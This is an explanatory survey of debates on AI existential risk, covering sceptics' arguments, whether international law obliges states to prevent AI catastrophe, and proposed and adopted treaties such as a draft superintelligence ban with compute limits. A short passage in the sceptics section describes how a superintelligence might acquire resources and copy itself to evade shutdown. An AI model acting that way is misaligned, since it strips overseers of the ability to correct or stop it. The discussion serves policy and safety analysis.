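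Even v, the value of a whole century of human life, is large. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth paying for simply because it protects people who are alive today. He sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. But he disputes the stronger claim that this work matters astronomically more than fighting poverty or disease.

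### Three arguments from sceptics

Academic philosophers have spent less time on the arguments the public hears most often against worrying about existential risk from AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected three of these arguments from interviews, opinion pieces and blogs and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion. They do not claim that any particular critic would accept their versions. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so the paper is not from a neutral source, but its reasoning is easy to check.

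They call the first one the distraction argument. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, invading privacy and treating people unfairly. Thorstad has made the same case on his blog. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
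- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, then it distracts people from present harm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and for the worry that came with it. Executives already had power, and those in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. Above all, they deny that more attention to one danger must mean less attention to another.

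They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some distraction. Their evidence is mainly examples, along with one blogger's findings that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. That comparison is not quite the right one, because interest in present harm could have grown and still have been smaller than it would have been if nobody had talked about extinction. Experiments can get closer to an answer by comparing people who have read about extinction with people who have not.

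A more conciliatory argument, the argument from human frailty, is that people cause AI disasters by being careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious. If human failings are necessary for any existential risk from AI, we can reduce the risk by dealing with those failings, for instance through better regulation and more careful design. We have good reasons to do that anyway, so on this view there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

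Swoboda and colleagues think that the last step fails, because people may have to study the extreme scenarios before they can know which failings matter most. They also object to the claim that human failings lie behind every AI disaster. In the ordinary sense of "failing", the claim may have exceptions, such as researchers who each act sensibly but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. If "failing" covers those cases too, the claim is true of every technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that people may be unable to overcome their failings in time, and may get only one chance with superintelligence.

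Some of the critics behind this argument expect a slow disaster, in which AI's present harms gradually get worse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar contrast in "Two types of AI existential risk: Decisive and accumulative". A decisive catastrophe comes suddenly, as when a superintelligence seizes control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover. If an accumulative catastrophe is a real possibility, much of the work on misinformation or unsafe products also addresses existential risk, and the choice between present and future dangers becomes less stark.

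The third argument is that humanity could prevent disaster at any of several points. People can decline to build a superintelligence. If they do build one, they can keep control of the power stations and chip factories it depends on, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker favors the first option, arguing that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

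Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could obtain money and computers and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This reasoning assumes a machine with extraordinary abilities, and Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion are a reason to question whether anyone will ever face one. The later checkpoints might work quite well against a less capable AI.

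*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that some technical methods for making AI systems accept being switched off carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the systems less capable. But it also suggests that a clearer view of the shutdown problem may raise difficulties for the traditional arguments for existential risk.

The remaining checkpoint is the one Pinker had in mind, which Swoboda and colleagues find the most promising. It would require people to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and then agree to stop. Developers have often been surprised by what their models can do, and still understand little of how they work. Agreeing to stop may be even harder. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, no leading company joined. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a bad sign for how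 companies would act with far more money at stake, though a voluntary pause is a poor test of what governments could achieve by law.

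## Does existing international law oblige states to prevent it?

No international court or treaty body has ruled that states must prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Some legal scholars argue that the duty exists even without a new treaty, because it follows from rules that states have already accepted for other dangers.

### Who writes about it

The best-known research group in this area grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. According to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, it started in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, which looked for the most useful questions for legal researchers to work on. Its founders considered pandemics, the design of institutions and other subjects before deciding that AI mattered most. They then dropped the other subjects and renamed the group the Institute for Law & AI. The institute's *Practical legal analysis for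 AI policy* describes three teams, none of them devoted to international law. One works on American law, one on EU law and one on more experimental ideas, such as AI systems that follow the law.

Other scholars approach the subject from neighbouring fields. Talks at the *2022 Multidisciplinary Forum on Longtermism and the Law Program* covered competition law for AI companies, legal activism about existential risk and the history of attempts to hold back technologies. In *Protecting Future People's Future*, Alemanno asks how governments could keep the promises they have made to future generations in constitutions and treaties.

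*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martinez and Winter 2022), by two founders of the Legal Priorities Project, reports a survey of more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. The respondents wanted the law to protect people in the far future much more than they thought it did. Most (74.5%) agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the world at least a hundred years from now, and 40.9% agreed for a thousand years. According to the Environmental Law Institute, about 90% of respondents thought that the law could grant standing (the right to bring a case) to people outside the country, 68% to people living up to a hundred years from now, and 51% to people living later than that.

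These answers are about what the law should or could do, so they do not show that the respondents thought international law already contains a duty to prevent extinction. It is also easy to favour more protection for future people in a survey that doesn't mention what others would have to give up for it.

### The precautionary principle

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (*Michigan Journal of International Law*, 2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the most detailed case that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin discloses having signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction.

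Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The most influential wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

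The Rio Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself. Treaties on the climate, biodiversity and other subjects contain similar wording, but they bind only the states that joined them. To reach AI, precaution has to belong to the law that binds every state. It could do so as custom, meaning a rule that states follow in practice and regard as binding, or as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues call it a general principle. International judges have been more hesitant:

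| Year | Who decided | View of the precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Outside environmental law, it still lacked an authoritative formulation |
| 2006 | WTO panel | No international court had authoritatively recognised it as custom or as a general principle |
| 2010 | International Court of Justice | It may help to interpret a treaty, but does not reverse the burden of proof |
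| 2011 | Seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | There was a trend towards making it part of custom |
| 2024 | International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | States must apply it when they control marine pollution from greenhouse gases |

Judges have become more favourable to the precautionary principle over time, but the two most supportive decisions are both about protecting the sea. Druzin and colleagues therefore need to show that the principle can also apply to AI. They point out that it has already spread beyond environmental law. A WTO agreement lets governments restrict imports provisionally when the evidence of a danger to health is incomplete, and EU judges apply the principle to public health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues also argue that environmental law was always partly about people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings "at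 the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

They compare AI today with climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled. That year, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

This is a good reason to apply precaution to AI, but it doesn't show that the law already requires it. Evidence of custom would include governments restricting AI because they believed the law required it. The nearest example Druzin and colleagues give is a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament asked for safety evaluations of AI and robots in line with the precautionary principle. They also complain that existing AI rules ignore extinction, which counts against the idea that states accept a duty to prevent it. They could reply that a general principle covers new dangers automatically,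 but the WTO's judges left it in doubt whether precaution is a general principle.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle, where it applies, obliges states to act. The Rio wording removes an excuse for delay, which is not quite an order to act. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the International Court of Justice, thought the principle could amount to an obligation. The seabed chamber came close to this view in 2011, when it held that states must take appropriate measures wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". James Crawford, in a standard textbook, took the more cautious view that the principle *justifies* regulation under uncertainty.

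Druzin and colleagues prefer the stronger reading. They would even require AI developers to prove their products safe, and would keep those products off the market until people fully understand the possible harm, including any existential threat. They admit that shifting the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. This requirement would also stop nearly all advanced AI, because even the developers do not fully understand their models.

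The weaker reading of the precautionary principle would still protect governments that choose to act, but it would not oblige others to do anything. If a country banned a foreign AI system as too dangerous, the exporter's government might complain to the WTO. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who are in the minority, and the country could defend its ban in much the same way.

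### What if precaution costs lives?

Critics of AI regulation say that precaution ignores what people lose by going without a technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein objected more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid them all.

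Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, he accepts a large margin of safety where people face a potential catastrophe and cannot assign a probability to it. Druzin and colleagues also distinguish cost-effectiveness, which the Rio wording requires, from cost-benefit analysis. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, so nobody has to show that the safety is worth more than the AI products people go without.

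This works best if the only possible catastrophe comes from building AI. But if superintelligence could protect people from other threats to their survival, as Bostrom hoped, not building it could also lead to catastrophe. More people would also die if medical progress slowed. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example by containing disease outbreaks.

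Extinction is permanent, while a delayed cure comes too late only for the people who die before it arrives. Precaution is therefore a much better argument for measures that cost little and cause short delays, such as testing models and making sure they can be shut down, than for a ban lasting decades.

### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues turn next to human rights law, largely because it has courts and committees that already hear complaints. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids states from arbitrarily taking life. Druzin and colleagues also regard the right to life as customary international law, and therefore binding even on states outside the treaty.

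The prohibition on arbitrary killing covers a government's own AI projects, such as military ones. Killing is arbitrary if it is out of proportion to its purpose, and no purpose could justify the extinction of humanity. But private companies do much of the work on advanced AI, and human rights treaties place duties on states rather than companies. The UN's guiding principles of 2011 say that businesses should respect human rights, but they are not legally binding.

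States also have a positive obligation to protect people's lives from threats the state did not create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site, a reservoir, hospitals and natural disasters. The duty would therefore apply whether the danger came from a government laboratory, a company or an AI system that nobody controlled. For dangerous activities, the Court expects governments to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision. The extension to private companies is the step in the argument with the firmest support in earlier cases.

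### Is a risk of unknown probability foreseeable?

The positive obligation covers only some threats. The Human Rights Committee, the expert group that monitors the Covenant, said in its 2019 General Comment 36 that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that waiting until the last minute would be like closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must guard against any grave, large-scale threat to life, even an uncertain one.

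Other decisions point to a narrower duty. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. In 1997, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case over the renewal of its licence because they had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

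The cases that Druzin and colleagues cite are also less helpful than they first appear:

- General Comment 36 endorses precaution explicitly, but only in its passage on the environment.
- In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered the threat to islanders from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. It found that Australia had violated other rights of theirs, but not their right to life.
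- In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on the precautionary principle in a case about industrial risks, but the right at stake was to private and family life.

A threat can be foreseeable without being likely. Governments can hardly say that nobody warned them about AI, when leading researchers have done so in public. But if a bare possibility were enough, states would have a duty to guard against every disaster that a qualified person could describe. The philosopher Henry Shue proposed a test for such cases, which McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, adopts for dangers to the whole of humanity. People can ignore the exact probability of a disaster if three things are true:

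1. The possible loss is massive.
2. The disaster is reasonably likely, because people understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up.
3. Preventing it would not cost too much.

Climate change passes the second part of this test far more easily than AI does. People know how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure them as they accumulate. McKinnon puts AI in a separate group of technological dangers, for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. Philosophers also dispute how an AI catastrophe would happen, as the arguments over alignment and an intelligence explosion show.

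A duty to investigate the danger is easier to defend than a duty to restrict AI, because a state can study the danger without first knowing how probable it is. In *Tătar*, Romania failed in a similar duty by neither seriously evaluating the risks nor informing the public. Courts also give governments considerable freedom in how they protect life. Britain, for instance, could cite the work of its AI Security Institute as evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

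The right to life would cover only part of existential risk. It protects people from being killed, so it wouldn't obviously apply if everyone survived but AI permanently took control of humanity's affairs.

### Duties to people in other countries

An AI system built in one country could kill people in all the others. The law on whether a state would be responsible for this is less settled than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They think it clearly would be, and rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about cross-border environmental damage.

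On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on climate change. It confirmed that states have a legal duty to prevent and mitigate climate harm and may be responsible if they fail. However, Jamali, in *Caution and Silence*, points out that the Court did not decide whether a polluting state owes *human rights* duties to people abroad who suffer the effects. It said only that the answer depends on each treaty. Other bodies have given conflicting answers:

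| Body | Decision | Can people harmed abroad rely on their human rights against the state where the harm began? |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Advisory opinion, 2017 | Yes, if the state effectively controls the activity that caused the harm |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | *Sacchi*, 2021 | Yes in principle, but it dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds |
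| European Court of Human Rights | *Duarte Agostinho*, 2024 | No, because the state must control the territory or the people affected |
| International Court of Justice | Advisory opinion, 2025 | Left open for climate harm |

The Inter-American approach would suit AI well. A government can regulate a laboratory on its own territory but has no control over the foreigners whom the laboratory's products might harm. In *Duarte Agostinho*, young people from Portugal brought claims against 33 states. The European Court feared that accepting the claims against foreign states would turn the European Convention into a global climate treaty, and it could raise much the same objection to claims about AI.

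Jamali finds more room for development in customary international law. It gives states a duty to prevent serious environmental harm to other states, whether or not they control the people harmed. A threatened country could therefore complain about a danger from abroad even if its citizens could not. But lawyers would again have to extend an environmental rule to cover AI.

Whether a state must also protect people abroad matters less for extinction than for climate change. Rising seas may displace people in a low-lying country while the largest emitters suffer much less. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people in the country that built it, and on any reading of the treaties a state must protect people on its own territory. A state that fully met that duty would also protect everyone else from extinction.

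The 2025 opinion is also an imperfect precedent because the Court could rely on detailed climate treaties and accepted that science can trace climate harm to emissions. A court asked about extinction from AI would have no treaty on the subject and no past case of the harm to study.

### Who could bring a claim?

Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about states that have accepted its complaints procedure. The United States has ratified the Covenant but not the protocol that sets up this procedure, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The European Court can hear cases against Britain or France, but the applicants would have to overcome its earlier rulings on remote dangers. Jamali notes that individuals from only nine states can apply directly to Africa's human rights court. Governments can sue each other at the International Court of Justice, but only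 if both consent.

These limits weaken one of the main reasons for looking to the law. Druzin and colleagues describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing ahead although all would be safer if they slowed down together. They say the dilemma is hard to escape unless an outside body enforces cooperation. Existing human rights courts could pressure European governments, but they have no comparable power over the two countries with the leading AI companies. Druzin and colleagues also hope that states will want to avoid a reputation for violating human rights, but that is a much weaker constraint than enforcement.

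An advisory opinion is more realistic, since the UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for one without the consent of the states it concerns. The Court's climate opinion began as a proposal by law students from the Pacific islands in 2019. Vanuatu took up the proposal, the General Assembly adopted it in March 2023, and the Court answered a little over two years later. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they can clarify the law for other courts. Campaigners would risk, however, that the Court might say no duty to prevent an AI catastrophe exists.

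### Postericide, a proposed crime

McKinnon, a political theorist, would use criminal law instead. She proposes a new international crime, postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Unlike Druzin and colleagues, she does not claim that existing law covers it.

The crime is creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. Nobody has to die for the crime to be complete, which matters because no court would be left to hold a trial after an extinction. McKinnon compares the crime to drunk driving, which is illegal even if the driver gets home safely.

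States or large companies would usually carry out such conduct, but international criminal courts try individuals. Prosecutors would have to connect a particular leader or executive to what the state or company did, as they already do for most international crimes.

McKinnon identifies two ways postericide would be new. International criminal law has no other crime of merely endangering people, although many countries have such crimes in their domestic law. On her account, it also punishes only intentional acts, whereas postericide would include reckless ones. She argues that these changes are justified because people in a world close to extinction would lose the security they need to enjoy any of their rights. Her case therefore doesn't depend on showing that human extinction would be bad.

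Postericide would not count as an international crime under Larry May's influential theory, under which such crimes must target people as members of some group smaller than humanity, such as an ethnic or religious group. McKinnon rejects this condition and prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough. Her position seems more reasonable here, since it would be odd for international criminal law to exclude a danger because it threatens everybody.

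McKinnon's two detailed examples in 2017 were both about the climate, and she mentioned AI only in passing. AI has since become more prominent in her work. According to the University of Exeter's *Manuscript workshop on Postericide* (2026), her forthcoming book names "AI gone rogue" as one way someone could commit the crime.

The drunk-driving comparison fits AI badly. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because they know how often drivers at each level cause fatal crashes, but there are no such figures for training a powerful AI model. Recklessness is a further difficulty because, on McKinnon's account, reckless people are aware that they are imposing an unacceptable danger on others. An executive who sincerely believed that AI posed no threat to humanity could not be guilty, while one who had publicly warned of extinction and carried on would be much easier to convict. Companies would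 then have a good reason to stop talking about the risk.

McKinnon accepts that a law against postericide might lead powerful people to hide what they were doing, which could make extinction more likely. Such a law might also further strain international criminal law, which is already fragile. Her 2017 paper leaves other questions unanswered, including what would excuse a defendant and what the punishment should be.

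The campaign to make ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, an international crime is further along but has run into similar trouble. A working group at the International Criminal Court is still looking for a workable definition. Opinio Juris' *Of Ecocide and Misanthropy* (2026) discusses a wording that covers reckless disregard for damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". The objection is that judges would weigh harm against benefits only after the event, although people are entitled to know beforehand what the law forbids. The same wording would be even harder to apply to AI, because experts disagree about both the harm and the benefits. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model could not tell whether it would be committing a crime.

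## What treaties and institutions have been proposed, and what have governments adopted?

Existing law imposes at most an uncertain duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, so some scholars and campaigners have drafted new law. They have proposed a general treaty on emerging technologies, an inspection agency and, most recently, a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Governments have adopted none of these proposals. They have accepted much milder texts, only a few of which mention losing control of AI.

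### From a general treaty to a limit on computing

Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law* (2013), published in an environmental law journal, made an early case for a treaty. It considers AI together with bioengineering and nanotechnology. Countries had already made international rules for climate change and biodiversity loss, but none clearly covered these technologies, so a country was largely free to develop them without safeguards. Wilson thought a catastrophe fairly unlikely but still wanted an international regulator because the damage could be irreversible.

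Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the nuclear treaties, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Chesterman's agency would offer a similar bargain for AI and help governments enforce a few global "red lines". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, expressed support for such an agency in 2023.

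The comparison with nuclear technology is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, but anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that nuclear experts had already warned about such differences, and proposes a regime designed for AI. Its rules would be tiered, with the strictest for the most dangerous systems and lighter ones for minor uses. International bodies would require developers to take safety measures, and would hold governments and companies accountable for misuse through disclosure requirements, outside oversight, a complaints process and penalties.

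*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system using more than a fixed amount of computation, or "compute", which is easier to define in a treaty than "dangerous AI". Some of its principles come from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

By 2026 the supporters of such proposals included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that inspects chemical weapons sites. Their *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that countries have governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for an outright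 ban and urges governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot", although Cappelen and colleagues thought a ban might need one.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

One of the most detailed drafts comes from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections.

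Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues would have preferred to regulate AI systems by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. They therefore chose limits on computing, which they measure in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

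| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, when retraining a model that already exists | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers could not train new general-purpose models of that size, but people could keep using existing ones, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

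The agreement would control chips much as nuclear treaties control uranium, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Within 120 days, each member would have to locate every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Members would submit an updated list every 90 days and need permission to move any chips.

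Inspectors would also look for secret projects. If one member suspected another, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Governments would interview AI researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to track the most important researchers, because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

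Enforcement would normally begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed and members had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow them to take "Protective Actions", even against countries that had never joined. Members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. A member that did so would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

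A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, as long as it first gave up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them. It would still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They also mention a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China would each install a switch that could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

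The agreement would have no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

### Could anyone detect a violation?

Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. They also calculate that sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Together, these figures show how quickly an ability that now requires a prohibited training run could come within reach of an unmonitored cluster:

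| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | About two years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About eight months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About twelve weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About four weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About nine days |

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They dislike restricting science but see no other way to make the agreement last. The agreement would depend more on this ban over time, but the ban would also be the hardest part to verify, because research is much harder to detect than a data centre. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unobserved.

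A more basic flaw is that, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, every Council member must consent to a challenge inspection. Either China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, as both do now. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Negotiators could fix the flaw by adopting that rule, but the two governments may insist on a veto as a condition of joining.

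### Rivalry between the great powers

A country that stopped AI development on its own would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to stop.

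President Donald Trump later made the American position plainer in his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly. He again rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (quoted in Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues answer that nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone. Leaders convinced of this would have little reason to cheat. But a leader who saw a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of dominating the world might still be tempted, and would suspect a rival of the same temptation. The agreement therefore depends on leaders being more worried than they might be if they accepted the 10% estimate that Scher and colleagues use repeatedly.

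One proposal is for the United States and China to start with small steps. They could promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then set up hotlines and warn each other of large training runs. The two countries have already agreed on a related point, affirming in 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Smaller countries might also object that two powerful governments could use the Council to amend the agreement without their consent. Other critics fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but think superintelligence would be worse, because under current conditions between one and ten people might control it. That comparison assumes superintelligence is coming soon. If it is not, the surveillance would reduce freedom for little gain.

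### How much evidence should a ban require?

Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They do not try to prove that superintelligence would be fatal. But nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor might fail and learn from past accidents, and the figure for AI has no such basis. Nuclear safety rules also still let people build reactors, whereas this agreement would stop an entire line of research.

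Scher and colleagues argue that governments cannot wait for much better evidence, because they have to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control its use as well as training, which would require far more intrusive rules. This is a sound argument for preparing early. Governments would lose little by setting up the chip register and the hotlines, for example, if the danger turned out to be small.

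The draft treats every unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose, which makes the argument for using force much weaker. Article XII calls for force to be a last resort, but a country outside the agreement could in principle face an air strike for training a model less powerful than some that already existed in 2025.

Such a strike would probably also be illegal. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it may strike first even when an attack is imminent. A training run abroad bears little resemblance to an armed attack. Members could promise one another not to retaliate, but they could not waive the rights of countries that refused to join.

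### What governments have accepted

Official texts differ in whether they mention extinction or loss of control, and in whether anyone has to obey them:

| Text | Extinction or loss of control? | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Control: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No | Signed by 28 countries and the EU |
| Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | Neither | Yes, for states that ratify it | Not in force at the end of 2025; needs five ratifications |
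| EU AI Act, 2024 | Control, in its explanatory preamble, in the same words as Bletchley | Yes | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No, companies choose whether to sign | Published July 2025 |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Neither; calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | No | Adopted without a vote |
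| UN resolution creating a scientific panel, August 2025 | Neither; asks for assessments of "opportunities, risks and impacts" | It creates the panel but does not regulate AI | Adopted |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Both; the 2025 edition mentions the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | No, it is a scientific review | Two full editions published |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Neither; calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | No | Endorsed by more than 80 countries |

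Only the International AI Safety Report mentions extinction. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, but independent experts wrote it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leading about a hundred contributors. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider extinction possible and that others find a loss of control implausible. Governments helped nominate the report's advisers, but that does not mean they accepted that AI could end humanity.

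The EU has gone furthest in turning the concern into legal duties. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid anyone to train such a model, since its limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

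The code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply.

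The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first legally binding treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe may join. Governments that ratify it must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides for itself. The convention leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt work on national security, so it would not cover a military project to build superintelligence.

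UN member states have mostly created forums for discussion. Stokel-Walker (2026) traces the main steps in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* Guterres set up an AI advisory body in 2023, and all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, promising more cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence and report every year, but they cover only non-military AI and may not tell governments what to do. Governments can discuss the findings at the dialogue.

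The AI panel could still give governments a shared account of the danger, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did before there was a climate treaty. But the AI panel's members might disagree about extinction as much as other experts do. The panel will also lose an early supporter when Guterres steps down. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, recall that he repeatedly said AI "must always be under human control", and they regard the choice of the next secretary-general as critical.

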